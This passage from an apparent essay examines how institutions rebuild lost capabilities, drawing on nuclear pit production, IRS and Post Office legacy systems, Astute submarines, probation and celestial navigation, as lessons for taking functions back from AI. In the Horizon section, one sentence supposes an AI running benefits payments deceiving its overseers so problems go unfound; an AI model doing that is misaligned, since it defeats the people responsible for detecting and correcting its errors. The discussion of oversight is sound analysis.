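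The longer-term plan is for 80 pits a year, 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. That plant should now be complete by September 2035 and cost more than $22 billion, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Wright's department still aims to reach 80 a year by 2030. Los Alamos would then have to make nearly all of them, although its planned capacity is 30.

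Counting from the 2014 law, rebuilding this capacity will take about 21 years if the Savannah River plant opens on time in 2035. Counting from 1989 gives 46 years, but that figure is misleading because the government didn't want many new pits for much of that time and was hardly trying to rebuild. The 2035 date is also uncertain. GAO complained in January 2023 that NNSA had neither a comprehensive schedule for pit production nor an adequate cost estimate, and both were still missing in early 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

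The known causes of delay have little to do with forgotten techniques. At Los Alamos, they include competing priorities and trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle radioactive items. But these explanations come from an audit of construction projects, which would probably not record time lost to mistakes by inexperienced staff. NNSA also cannot just rebuild Rocky Flats from the drawings, because a modern plant must meet safety and environmental standards that the old one did not. An organisation that takes back a function after thirty years may likewise find that the way its former staff worked is no longer acceptable.

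### The Nth Country Experiment

The United States kept its weapons laboratories open throughout, so neither restart began from nothing. The Livermore laboratory came closer to testing uninvention in the 1960s, when officials wanted to know whether a country without access to secret information could design a bomb. They called this unknown future nuclear power the "Nth country".

In spring 1964, the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon from public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers for calculations but had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that an expert could not unintentionally reveal, by raising an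 eyebrow for example, that they were on the wrong track.

Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. If the design would have worked, the experiment is strong evidence against uninvention, at least for a simple first weapon. The three had no designer to learn from and started with none of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi consider crucial.

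It is less clear whether the design would have worked. Frank told the designers afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima, and an internal State Department notice called the design workable. But Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the official critique, though heavily censored, is much less positive. Livermore's calculations did not match the designers' numbers, and the critics thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, but calls this a hunch.

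The designers could not tell whether their design would work. According to the Nuclear Museum, they concluded that they had succeeded partly because civilian officials looked stunned at their briefings and weapons scientists looked unsurprised. The rules of the experiment had previously kept this kind of feedback from them. Only Livermore's experienced staff, who had computer codes that were not available to the designers, could judge the design properly. An actual Nth country would have had no such staff and would have needed a test explosion to find out whether its design worked.

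The three were also unusually able. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also never had to make anything. The experiment's final report estimated that producing the plutonium would require facilities costing about $60 million and several hundred workers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is therefore stronger for the skilled work of making a weapon, and for confidence that it will work, than for the basic design. The uninvention they describe would probably slow a country down and leave it less sure of its weapons, but the Nth Country Experiment gives little reason to think it would prevent a determined government from starting again.

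### What documents can restore

People with the right general training can recover much of a lost capability from documents. Dobson and his colleagues could use the open literature because they were physicists, just as AccComp's staff could learn from old client files because they were accountants. A delegated function is easier to recover while people elsewhere still practise and teach the underlying profession. If AI took over most accounting in every firm, a company in AccComp's position might have the files but nobody who could understand them.

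Old data also becomes harder to interpret as methods change. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists trying to work out how to use modern physics to interpret test results from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades.

Accurate records can also mislead. While refurbishing the B61 bomb, NNSA tested it against a military requirement from the 1960s, including under conditions the armed forces no longer used. According to GAO, NNSA spent time and money trying to develop a new material to meet that requirement, which the military did not formally change until March 2006. NNSA needed someone familiar with current operations to tell it that the requirement was obsolete.

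Experienced people are hardest to replace when someone has to judge whether the work is good enough. Without them, a team can still learn if it has a reliable test of the finished product. AccComp's clients and the tax agency noticed when its figures were wrong, and the Fogbank team could check its batches against the design requirements. Losing experienced people does far more damage when mistakes take years to appear or the only real test is a disaster.

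People also relearn how to do something faster when they know it is possible. The Nth Country report listed this knowledge among the young physicists' advantages over wartime Los Alamos, where nobody could be sure that a bomb would work. A team that knows the goal is achievable can treat each failure as a mistake to correct, and its managers have a reason to keep funding the work. NNSA kept working on Fogbank after the bad batches of 2007 partly because earlier workers had made it, although the same knowledge had led the agency to drop the substitute in 2000.

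People taking a function back from AI will usually have the advantage of knowing that humans can do the work, if humans once did it. If an AI system has developed a method that no person has ever used, they will know that the result is achievable but may not know whether people could achieve it.

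## Tax and post office computer systems that could not be retired

NNSA could make a bad batch of Fogbank, test it and work out what had gone wrong, but an organisation can't experiment like that on a computer system it needs every day. The US tax agency and the British Post Office have spent years and large sums trying to retire such systems, and both still use them. Programmers call these legacy systems, meaning old systems that stay in use because replacing them would be too risky or expensive, or because nobody understands them well enough to replace them.

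### How rules end up only in the code

Suppose that in 1991, long before the city in the earlier example handed its payroll to AI, an arbitrator ruled that firefighters hired before 1978 must have their overtime rounded up to the next half-hour. A programmer added two lines to the payroll program, and the ruling went into a filing cabinet. The programmer retired in 2009. The two lines contain a date and a rounding instruction but no explanation. A younger colleague who finds them can't tell whether they are a mistake, an expired rule or a legal obligation, so he leaves them alone. Leaving such lines alone is sensible each time, but after forty years the program has thousands of them.

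Meanwhile, other systems come to depend on the program, including its oddities. The pension office reads a monthly file in which the payroll program writes missing dates as zeros, and its staff have adapted their software to expect the zeros. Anyone who changes them will now break that software. Engineers often find out what a part does by removing it and seeing what fails, but here that would put 6,000 people's wages at risk, and some errors would stay hidden until an employee retired.

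Many old programs are written in assembly language, which makes this worse. The programmer has to spell out the processor's individual steps, and one line of a modern language can correspond to many lines of assembly. A reader can therefore follow every step and still not see what the steps are for.

### The Individual Master File

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which dates from the Kennedy administration. Its programs are written in assembly language and COBOL, a business language of similar age. Almost every other IRS system depends directly or indirectly on the file's output, according to the Government Accountability Office's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). The agency's computers serve about 163 million taxpayers, so clerks could never take over the work. The fallback is instead people's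 ability to understand, change and replace the software.

The IRS first tried to replace the file with the Customer Account Data Engine, or CADE. It began with simple tax returns, added more complicated ones each year, and was eventually meant to hold more than 200 million individual and business accounts. Nextgov's *IG* (2007) reported that in 2007 the agency planned to put 33 million returns through CADE but cut this to 11 million because the latest version needed performance improvements and upgrades. The agency abandoned CADE in 2009, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, and started CADE 2 the same year.

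The first stage of CADE 2 was a new database. TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS, found in *Customer Account Data Engine 2 Database Deployment Is Experiencing Delays* (2013) that the database was not accurate, complete or available enough, and that its estimated cost had risen sharply. Later stages were also delayed.

| Goal | Earlier plan | Later plan or result |
|---|---|---|
| New database | $47.7 million | $83 million, due January 2014 |
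| Replace selected core functions | 2014 | 2023 |
| Replace the whole file | 2030 (plan reported in 2021) | Fiscal 2028 (plan in September 2024) |
| Put the two hardest programs into a modern language | January 2025 | Mid-2025 |

The IRS moved its target date for replacing the whole file about two years earlier, even though between those two plans it had suspended two projects essential to the replacement. GAO reported in January 2023 that the completion dates for those projects were unknown. By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion on replacing the file. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program*, the IRS had once expected to finish a broader modernisation by fiscal 2024 for $2.3 billion to $2.7 billion, including retiring millions of lines of old code.

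Lost expertise was one cause of the delays. In a text from about 2017, carried by Tax Notes, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) wrote that the loss of key experts on the file had led the IRS to suspend projects and might force it to postpone planned functions. TIGTA also blamed the annual filing season, competing projects, slow contracting, ageing architecture and outdated languages, so nobody can say how much sooner the IRS would have finished if it had kept its experts. The loss did make the IRS concentrate on rebuilding the file itself while some people could still explain it.

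Few such people remain. The IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* describes incoming staff as increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages and data structures, which leaves that knowledge with some employees who are already eligible to retire. In 2025 the government cut the agency's workforce. The plan mentions collecting equipment from 20,100 employees who had taken deferred resignation, an offer that probably appealed most to people close to retirement. GAO found that the cuts "were not targeted or strategic", according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts leave filing season operations, modernization work ‘in flux’*. The cuts covered the whole agency, and the number of people who left and understood the Individual Master File may have been small, but with so few experts to begin with, losing even a handful would matter.

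### Translating the hardest programs

In April 2016 the IRS set up a project to translate the file's two most complex programs from assembly into Java, a widely used modern language. These programs post transactions to taxpayers' accounts and settle what is owed. According to TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), the agency's standard for success was that the new programs' output had to match the old programs' output.

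Testers ran the same data through both versions and sorted the differences into three groups: errors in the Java, faults or inconsistencies in the old file that the comparison revealed, and differences that the IRS chose to leave after checking that they did no harm to other systems. At first, the new version took 4.6 hours for a job with a three-hour limit. It met the limit after the team doubled the number of logical partitions (sections of the mainframe) that it ran on.

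The IRS required 38 defect-free processing cycles before it would run the new programs alongside the old ones in live operation. By September 2023 the project team knew it would miss that target. In November the chief information officer approved a different plan, to start live parallel running in April 2024 and keep fixing defects along the way. The new programs would not run during a peak filing season until after the switch in January 2025. The agency would also have to maintain the old file in case it needed to switch back. It estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million.

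The IRS delayed the switch anyway. In September 2024 its commissioner, Danny Werfel, said the agency would keep running the old and new systems in parallel through another tax season and switch in summer 2025. An official told Nextgov/FCW (*IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season*, 2024) that the agency wanted to encounter as many unusual cases as possible.

Some arithmetic shows why that was worth paying for. If a rule affects one return in ten million, a test on a million returns has about a 90% chance of missing it:

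(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90.

A season of 160 million returns would contain about 16 such cases. But some rules apply only after a certain kind of disaster, or only to people who file five years late. If nobody in that position files in a given year, that year's returns can't test the rule, and someone still has to read the code.

In March 2025 the IRS told GAO that it had paused its modernisation programmes, including this one, to reconsider its priorities. The translated engine still went into production, and the IRS reports that it has run consistently since mid-2025. This is a real achievement after so many failures, although the agency is reporting on its own work. Much of the file has yet to be converted. The IRS has put Java versions of some of the jobs that prepare transactions for posting into production. It plans to finish moving these jobs out of assembly in 2026 and 2027,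 and to begin work on the ones that finalise accounts.

### Horizon

The British Post Office had a more urgent reason to stop using its system. Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon, the accounting software that branches began using in 1999. Errors in it made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran the branches. Nearly 1,000 people were wrongly convicted, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*. In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk they had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Branches still use a later version in 2026.

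The Post Office needed Fujitsu's help to replace Fujitsu with another supplier. In a 2021 contract notice, the Post Office listed what it needed from the company to leave: access to some of its intellectual property, a process for replacing worn-out hardware and software, and cooperation in handing the work to a new supplier.

The Post Office first tried to build a replacement itself, called New Branch IT. The project was due to finish by March 2024 for £200 million, but estimates rose as high as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. It then gave up and looked for outside suppliers.

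Each delay in replacing Horizon meant paying Fujitsu for longer. One extension, which the Post Office attributed to the late replacement, included an estimated £21 million for "technical debt", meaning repairs and upgrades it had put off. The extension to March 2026 cost £40.8 million, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office Horizon scandal victims criticise £40M Fujitsu contract extension*. The next one, to March 2027, costs £41 million before VAT, the Post Office confirmed in response to a freedom of information request. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* cites sources who said Fujitsu might stay until 2028 while its successor takes over. Fujitsu has earned more than £2.5 billion from Horizon since the contract began.

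The latest plan separates running the old system from replacing it. In May 2026 the Post Office chose the consultancy Accenture to take over Horizon for £322.8 million, and the US company OneView Commerce to supply new branch counter software for £169.2 million. OneView Commerce (2026) announced on 24 August that its contract had been signed, after three delays. The company promises to introduce the software in phases, but the detailed timetable is still to come. Fujitsu will support the work until it formally leaves, according to LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*.

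Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. Press accounts of New Branch IT emphasise cost and complexity, and a government spokesperson quoted in The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* blamed past under-investment. Fujitsu presumably still has people who understand Horizon. The IRS was losing knowledge as its staff retired, whereas much of the knowledge the Post Office needed belonged to somebody else.

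Horizon also bears on K, how long an old system can safely keep running after its owner decides to stop using it. An organisation may keep using a system for years after finding it untrustworthy. The Post Office still uses Horizon seven years after the High Court ruling because its branches have to stay open. A government that lost confidence in an AI system running its benefits payments might also keep it on while looking for a replacement. Horizon's engineers could fix bugs once they had found them, but if the AI were deceiving its overseers, they could not rely on finding the problem.

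### What each way out requires people to know

A team that rewrites a system from scratch needs to know the most about the old one, because any rule it fails to list will be missing from the new version. Starting with easy cases, as the IRS did with CADE, postpones this difficulty, since the hard cases are likely to contain most of the forgotten rules. It also means running two systems until the hard cases are done.

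Packaged software already works for the supplier's other customers, so a buyer needs to know which of its own practices it can give up and which ones the law or its customers require. OneView's chief executive says its product will meet the Post Office's aims without customisation. This may be true of selling stamps, but no Post Office branch has yet used the software. AccComp's managers also thought a standard platform would be enough, and lost the depreciation entries. The Post Office has at least arranged for Accenture to work on the systems behind the counter, so it isn't relying on the package for everything.

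Translation takes the least knowledge to start, because a programmer can turn an instruction into Java without knowing which tax law it came from. The new program keeps any rules that people have forgotten. In the payroll example, the firefighters would still get their overtime, but nobody would know why. The IRS gains a program that more people can read, and it expects to maintain the new systems with common technical skills, "assuming training in tax administration". That is a large assumption, because Java programmers are easy to hire but won't know why an account settles the way it does.

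Running the old and new systems side by side can test any of these methods, but somebody has to decide which answer is right when the two disagree. The IRS could mostly trust its old file, which had been processing returns for sixty years, but the Post Office can't rely on Horizon in the same way. If Horizon and the new software disagree about a branch's balance, staff have to count the cash and trace the transactions, and to do that they need to understand the accounts independently of both systems.

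Parallel running can also go on for years. British police still use the Police National Computer, which dates from 1974 and was due for replacement by 2020. Its successor already works, but not every police body has moved to it, so the government pays for both. When the ministry responsible asked companies about maintaining the old system, none responded, and it gave Fujitsu a £9.5 million contract directly, according to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*. That contract ends in March 2027, when the final migration is supposed to begin, and the government doesn't expect to switch the old system off until late 2027 or early 2028.

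### AI that reads old code

AI tools might make all of this much easier because they can read and translate code quickly and cheaply, but the evidence from the Individual Master File is modest. The IRS reports that AI-assisted tools helped improve the performance of some of its translated Java code. It doesn't credit AI with the translation itself, and it gives no error rate or comparison with programmers working alone. The main translation project began in 2016, years before AI tools could program well, so its success isn't evidence that they help.

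The IRS's test would work just as well on an AI translator. An auditor could withhold several past filing seasons' returns from the AI, run them through the old and new programs, and count the mismatches. Because the old program supplies the right answers, nobody would have to rely on the vendor to judge the result. Passing would show that the AI had copied the program's behaviour on those returns, but not that anyone at the agency understood the program.

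If the AI also wrote an accurate manual explaining every rule, the IRS could recover in months what it had lost over decades, and new staff could learn from it. This may well answer the worry about legacy systems for rules that people can work out from the code, but some of what the agency lost was never in the code. An AI that read the city's payroll program would correctly describe what the two lines about overtime do, but it would not find the reason for them, because the arbitrator's ruling is in a filing cabinet. A wrong guess at the reason could be worse than none, because a programmer who believes that a rule has expired will delete it. Scanning the cabinets would help, and AI would probably search them better than people could.

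The other worry is that the understanding would then exist only in the AI. A programmer who can ask the AI about any line has little reason to learn how the program works, just as AccComp's accountants rarely opened the explanations built into their software. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment also understood their code less well when an agent had edited it.

Another company's AI could read the same Java, so losing one supplier would probably hurt the IRS less than losing its last few assembly programmers. If the IRS had to stop using AI altogether, it would still have the code but would need people who could read it and knew enough tax law to judge it.

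The agency could check for this fairly cheaply. Congress changes the tax code often, so once a year the IRS could have a team with no AI tools take one real change, predict which accounts it will affect, and write and test the code. The time they took would directly measure part of the rebuild time, and the accounts they failed to predict would point to the rules that people no longer understood without the AI.

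## Governments that contracted work out and then needed it back

The IRS employs the people who maintain its tax file, but when a government contracts out a service, most of the people who know the work are employed by the contractor. This is why the Post Office needed Fujitsu's help to stop relying on the company. The government is still responsible for a service it has contracted out, and may later want to take it back.

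*Governing the Hollow State* (Milward and Provan, 2000) uses "hollow state" as a metaphor for governments that increasingly rely on third parties, often nonprofits, to deliver social services and act in the state's name. Milward writes in *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (Government Executive, 2015) that in some countries you could spend days touring the health or job-training system without meeting a government employee who delivers the services. He approves of involving companies and nonprofits but worries that contracting out can grow faster than a government's ability to control it.

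### What an intelligent customer has to know

British officials call a buyer with enough expertise to keep control an "intelligent customer". The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses nuclear sites, defines the term in detail. Under its *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a company that runs a nuclear site must understand when it needs outside work, specify that work, set the standards for it, supervise it, and judge whether to accept the result.

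For example, a company may pay contractors to write its safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. Its own staff must then check that the contractors used the right data and assumptions, challenge the analysis and lead the presentation to the regulator, but they don't have to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves. An intelligent customer therefore needs some experts, but far fewer than an organisation that does everything in-house. A company must have enough people for its own work, enough to supervise contractors on site, and enough to specify and accept what contractors deliver, and ONR counts each group separately.

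ONR also wants companies to plan for losing a contractor by considering how scarce the contractor's skills are, how much the work depends on knowledge of the site, and how quickly they could find a replacement. ONR recognises that a company's use of contractors may have grown over the years without a coherent policy. It lists decisions about contractors among the direct contributors to several disasters and near misses, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010.

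### The Astute submarines

Until the 1990s Britain's Ministry of Defence was an unusually well-informed buyer of submarines. A shipyard at Barrow built most of the nuclear ones, but the ministry and the Royal Navy employed hundreds of engineers and designers to do the initial design. The ministry also kept about 50 people at the yard to check the work. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study by the research institute RAND for the ministry, describes what happened when the ministry gave up most of this expertise and oversight for the Astute class of attack submarines.

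The Cold War was over and the government wanted a smaller state. The previous class, Vanguard, had stayed within its approved budget, but officials thought the yard had made too much money on it. They expected a private company to manage the whole project for less. The ministry therefore made the contractor responsible for the design, adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off", and cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four.

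Industry was losing expertise at the same time. Almost 20 years had passed since the design of the Vanguard class. The yard's workforce had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and many of its remaining designers were busy with surface ships. Many approved suppliers had left the business when orders stopped.

The winning bidder, GEC Marconi, had never designed a submarine. The ministry liked its bid because it was cheaper and more innovative than the one from VSEL, which owned the Barrow yard. GEC Marconi bought the yard during the competition but kept its design team outside London, away from the people who had worked on Vanguard. In March 1997 it signed a £2.4 billion contract to design the class and build three boats. To lower the price, the two sides had cut the allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million.

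Several of their assumptions were wrong. They expected only four of the 13 major systems to be new, but ten were new or needed extensive changes. They thought three-dimensional design software would save labour, but it added to the cost. The contract paid for pipe and cable by the amount installed, so the yard installed them before the design was finished and later had to rip some out. Nobody had a complete plan to measure progress against. In August 2002, more than five years after signing, the ministry and the contractor found that the project was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

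The ministry and BAE Systems, which by then owned the business, renegotiated the contract in 2003. The ministry added about £430 million, and BAE Systems absorbed about £250 million. By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion (53%) above the original price, and the first boat was 57 months late. RAND takes these figures from the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

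The ministry also asked the American submarine builder Electric Boat for help through a military sales agreement with the US government. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, a dozen or so at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They helped set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard more efficient ways to assemble a hull. Eventually an Electric Boat employee ran the Astute project at Barrow.

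### Judging the work and doing it

The shipyard had partly lost the ability to design and build a nuclear submarine, and the ministry had lost much of its ability to judge the yard's progress. Each loss made the other worse, but they have different remedies.

If the ministry had kept its 50 people at Barrow, they would probably have noticed well before 2002 that the yard was building from unfinished drawings. They could not have supplied the designers the yard lacked, though, so the first boat would still have been late. Conversely, a well-practised yard might have delivered a sound submarine to a buyer who understood little about it, but the buyer would have had to take the yard's word that it was sound.

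The ministry needed fairly few people to recover its ability to judge the work. It raised its staff at Barrow to more than 30 and took back responsibility for the design from the fourth boat onwards. The yard needed much more help, and could get it only because the United States had kept designing submarines and was willing to share what it knew. That help included tacit knowledge as well as drawings, which is presumably why some of the Americans had to be at Barrow.

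Expertise alone would not have been enough. RAND doubts that the ministry could have done much even if it had known about the problems, because it had given the contractor authority over the design. Any change the ministry demanded could also have raised the price it was trying to hold down. Officials also did not always use the expertise they still had. The ministry signed the contract even though its own cost estimate was higher than the contract price. People RAND interviewed thought somebody should have recognised that the price was "too good to be true".

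No one can say how much of the £1.35 billion came from lost skill. Inflation was higher than assumed in the contract, the yard had less other work to spread its overheads across, and it changed owners three times in less than five years. RAND relied on earlier reports and interviews with people from the ministry and the yard, who had an interest in defending their own decisions.

The cost of avoiding another gap is a little clearer. When the government delayed the next class of submarines, it slowed work on Astute so that the yard would not run out of submarines to build. According to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011*, this added £200 million to the forecast cost and delayed the boats by an average of 28 months. The slowdown was also meant to save money in the short term, so the £200 million is not purely the cost of preserving skills. RAND argues that governments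 should compare the cost of avoiding such a gap with the cost of starting again after it, rather than always avoid one.

The deliberate delay also makes lateness a poor measure of lost skill on the later boats. The National Audit Office's later review, *The Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, put the class an average of 27 months behind schedule and found that risks related to skills had persisted for ten years. The yard had delivered five of the seven boats by the time of a 2023–24 government review, according to UK Defence Journal's *Astute submarine programme overcoming challenges*.

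### Probation in England and Wales

Probation officers supervise people who have left prison or are serving their sentences in the community. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the service in England and Wales. Companies led by the private sector took over low- and medium-risk offenders, while a public body, the National Probation Service, kept mainly high-risk ones. The National Audit Office concluded that these reforms were poor value for money, and in June 2021 the government took all the work back.

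The probation service has struggled since the work returned, although taking it back should have been easier than restarting submarine design. The state had never stopped doing probation work and had kept the cases that demand the most skill. The vacancy rates in the table come from an account of a parliamentary inquiry in Solicitor News' *England and Wales Probation Service pushed towards collapse*, and the other figures come from the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025).

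| Measure | Around the time of the return | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Performance targets met | 8 of 16 (July 2021 to March 2022) | 7 of 27 (2024–25) |
| Vacancy rate for probation officers | 14% (2021) | 21% (2025) |
| Staff with four years' experience or less | 28% (March 2021) | 38% (March 2025) |
| High-risk share of offenders in the community | 12% (June 2021) | 22% (December 2024) |

The total probation caseload hardly changed, at around 240,000 people, but the number of high-risk cases, which only qualified probation officers may handle, rose by 88%, from 19,399 to 36,413. In March 2025 the service was 1,479 qualified officers short. Training an officer takes up to 27 months, so even if the service had recruited enough trainees that month and nobody had left, it might not have filled the gap until the summer of 2027.

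Inspectors found that probation staff had adequately assessed the risk of serious harm in only 28% of cases in 2024, compared with 60% in 2018–19, when the companies still held their contracts. The inspectorate changed its methods between the two periods, so the real fall may be smaller. For HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National inspection April 2025* (2025), inspectors also examined how the service is run nationally, reviewing individual cases and holding 66 meetings and focus groups with its leaders. They rated both leadership and staffing "Requires improvement", the second-lowest of four grades.

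The service has coped by doing less. Since 2022, local units with too much work have been able to pause some rehabilitation courses and concentrate on high-risk offenders. In an average month of 2024–25, 46 of the 108 units were not doing everything the rules require. In 2024 the service generally stopped contact with offenders during the last third of their supervision after prison, and in 2025 it began ending supervision of some lower-risk offenders after 16 weeks. The service does not yet know how these changes have affected reoffending.

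A payroll office that failed to pay some staff would get complaints within days. A probation service can run in a reduced form for years, because the resulting harm is spread over many victims of later crimes and is hard to trace back to a missed appointment. This gives the government more time to rebuild the service, but also makes it easier to put off funding the work.

### Why probation got worse

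Most of the measured decline happened after the contracts ended, and contracting out was not the only cause. Some of the growth in inexperienced staff came from the remedy, because recruiting many trainees increases the number of beginners. Turnover also increased.

Money and demand explain much of the difficulty. The National Audit Office found that HM Prison & Probation Service (HMPPS), the agency in charge, met its recruitment targets for trainees but had set them below what it thought it needed, partly because it could not afford or train more people. It also postponed improvements to its computer systems for lack of funds. HM Inspectorate of Probation reported that offices in Oxfordshire and Berkshire struggled to recruit and keep staff because they are near London and offered no financial incentives. The government has since promised additional investment, which HMPPS (2026) expects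 to reach up to £700 million a year by 2028/29, nearly half of what the service cost in 2023–24.

The pandemic left a backlog of unpaid work, which courts impose as a punishment. In 2024–25, 63% of offenders completed it within 12 months, against a target of 75%. Then overcrowded prisons began releasing people early, which gave probation staff more to do.

The reorganisation itself probably did some harm. Staff told the National Audit Office that constant change, on top of the shortages, had made it harder to improve their work. The auditors did not assess how HMPPS carried out the return in 2021, so their figures describe the service afterwards rather than the cost or quality of the transition.

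Contracting out may still have had a delayed effect, for example if experienced officers left because of the split and took their knowledge with them. Researchers could test this by comparing staff who came from the companies with those who had stayed in the public service. Both groups would need to be given similar cases, because before 2021 the two groups supervised different kinds of offender.

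HMPPS also did not know how much work it had taken back. In 2022 it recognised that it needed to check its assumptions about how long each task took, and it began asking frontline staff. By 2024 it had concluded that its estimate of the staff needed to supervise sentences was about 34%, or 5,400 full-time posts, too low. That figure allows less time for tasks that managers thought staff could learn to do faster. Using the times staff reported, the underestimate was about 40%, or 6,900 posts. The service had been running with roughly half the staff it needed for this work.

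It is unclear whether contracting out caused this mistake, since the public half of the service could have measured its own work at any time. Doing the work in-house did not guarantee that managers understood it. An organisation planning to take a function back from AI could make the same mistake, and would then underestimate how long rebuilding would take even if it counted its staff carefully.

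### When contracting out or taking back works

Milward argues from his research into the hollow state that contractors can perform reasonably well when the arrangement is fairly stable, control is reasonably centralised between the government and a lead contractor, and there is enough money for the number of people they serve. *Managing the hollow state* (Milward and Provan, 2003) describes part of that research, a study of mental health services in four cities and a four-year follow-up in one of them.

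Probation itself provides some support for this view. After 2021 HMPPS kept buying specialist help for offenders, such as accommodation services, through 138 contracts worth more than £300 million. Performance under these contracts improved while the core service got worse. By October 2024 all except the accommodation contracts met their targets for timeliness, and audits of the 22 largest found some gains in quality since 2022.

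HMPPS knows less about whether this help works. It relies on the providers to report results, and it does not check all of them. Even the providers report that a third of completed referrals did not fully achieve what they were meant to. A buyer needs more expertise to judge whether an offender's life has changed than to count late appointments.

The defence ministry's recovery of design responsibility is a modest example of successfully taking a function back. RAND found that relations with BAE Systems had greatly improved and that the programme seemed to be moving in the right direction. The ministry had the advantages of needing dozens of people rather than thousands, having always kept ultimate responsibility for nuclear safety, and having a working design to use as the specification by the fourth boat. The contractor also continued building the boats.

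There are probably many easier cases that attract less attention, because auditors have more reason to investigate a service in trouble. A council that takes back rubbish collection, for example, can hire the contractor's drivers, and another company can fill in if the council falls behind. Residents will complain the same day if a lorry misses their street. The council needs little specialist knowledge to judge the result, and mistakes are easy to correct.

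### Buying work from an AI supplier

HMPPS now hopes technology will relieve some of the pressure. It has a programme to cut workloads by 25% and has developed an AI transcription tool to reduce paperwork. A probation officer who was at a meeting can judge the transcript fairly easily, but she would find it harder to judge an AI system's assessment of how dangerous somebody is, especially if she were one of the many staff with four years' experience or less.

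ONR's guidance does not cover AI suppliers, but its questions apply well to them. The city that handed its payroll to AI should be able to explain how it wrote the specification, why it chose that supplier, how it knows the payslips are right, and how it would pay people if the contract ended. If it answers all of these questions by citing the supplier's own reports, it is in the same position as the defence ministry in 2001, which had four people at Barrow and did not know how late its submarines were.

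When a government ends a contract for work done by people, it can usually hire those people. But an AI supplier may employ engineers who understand the system and nobody who has ever prepared a payslip, so a city that hired the supplier's whole staff could still be unable to run payroll by hand.

The city may also struggle to find people who can judge the work. ONR's approach assumes that the people checking a contractor's analysis have learned enough about such work somewhere. Some of the defence ministry's experts came from the Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, whose members trained by working at dockyards and shipyards, but the corps stopped recruiting when the government cut back. Once the city can no longer hire payroll clerks from other employers, its reviewers will have to prepare some payslips themselves to learn to spot errors.

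## The US Navy's return to navigation by the stars

Britain's defence ministry recovered from its submarine troubles partly because the Americans had kept designing submarines. The US Navy had similar help from within the United States in 2015, when it started teaching future officers to navigate by the stars again after years of relying on GPS satellites.

The navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between a star and the horizon, and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the point on Earth directly beneath the star at that moment. If the star is 50° above the horizon, the ship is 90 − 50 = 40° away from that point. Each degree is 60 nautical miles, so the ship is somewhere on a circle 2,400 nautical miles from the point. A second star gives a second circle. The circles cross in two places, usually so far apart that the navigator knows which one is right. The time must be exact because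 the Earth is turning, and at the equator an error of four seconds moves the calculated position by a nautical mile. Between star sightings, the navigator estimates the ship's position from its course and speed, a method called dead reckoning.

The accuracy of celestial navigation depends heavily on skill. DVIDS's *Written in the Stars* (2020), a Navy news story, says the method places a ship within 30 to 50 nautical miles of its true position, but that a skilled quartermaster, an enlisted sailor who specialises in navigation, can get within one. GPS is accurate to within feet. The difference could run a ship aground near a coast, but it hardly matters in the open ocean, because a crew whose position is wrong by five nautical miles will still see land from much farther away, as Stanford@SEA's *Celestial Navigation* points out.

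### What the Navy stopped teaching

The Naval Academy at Annapolis, which trains Navy officers, had taught celestial navigation for more than a century. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), a review in the 1990s found the required course outdated. The academy cut it in 1998, after its head consulted ship commanders, and added lessons on computer navigation. Some teaching seems to have continued until 2006, when the academy says it dropped the subject.

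| Where | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Naval Academy | Full course in 1998, the rest in 2006 | 2015 |
| Officer training at civilian universities | 2000 | Trial courses at three units from about 2015 |
| Navy training after commissioning or enlistment | 2006 | 2011 for ships' navigators, about 2016 or 2017 for quartermasters |
| Merchant Marine Academy | Never | |

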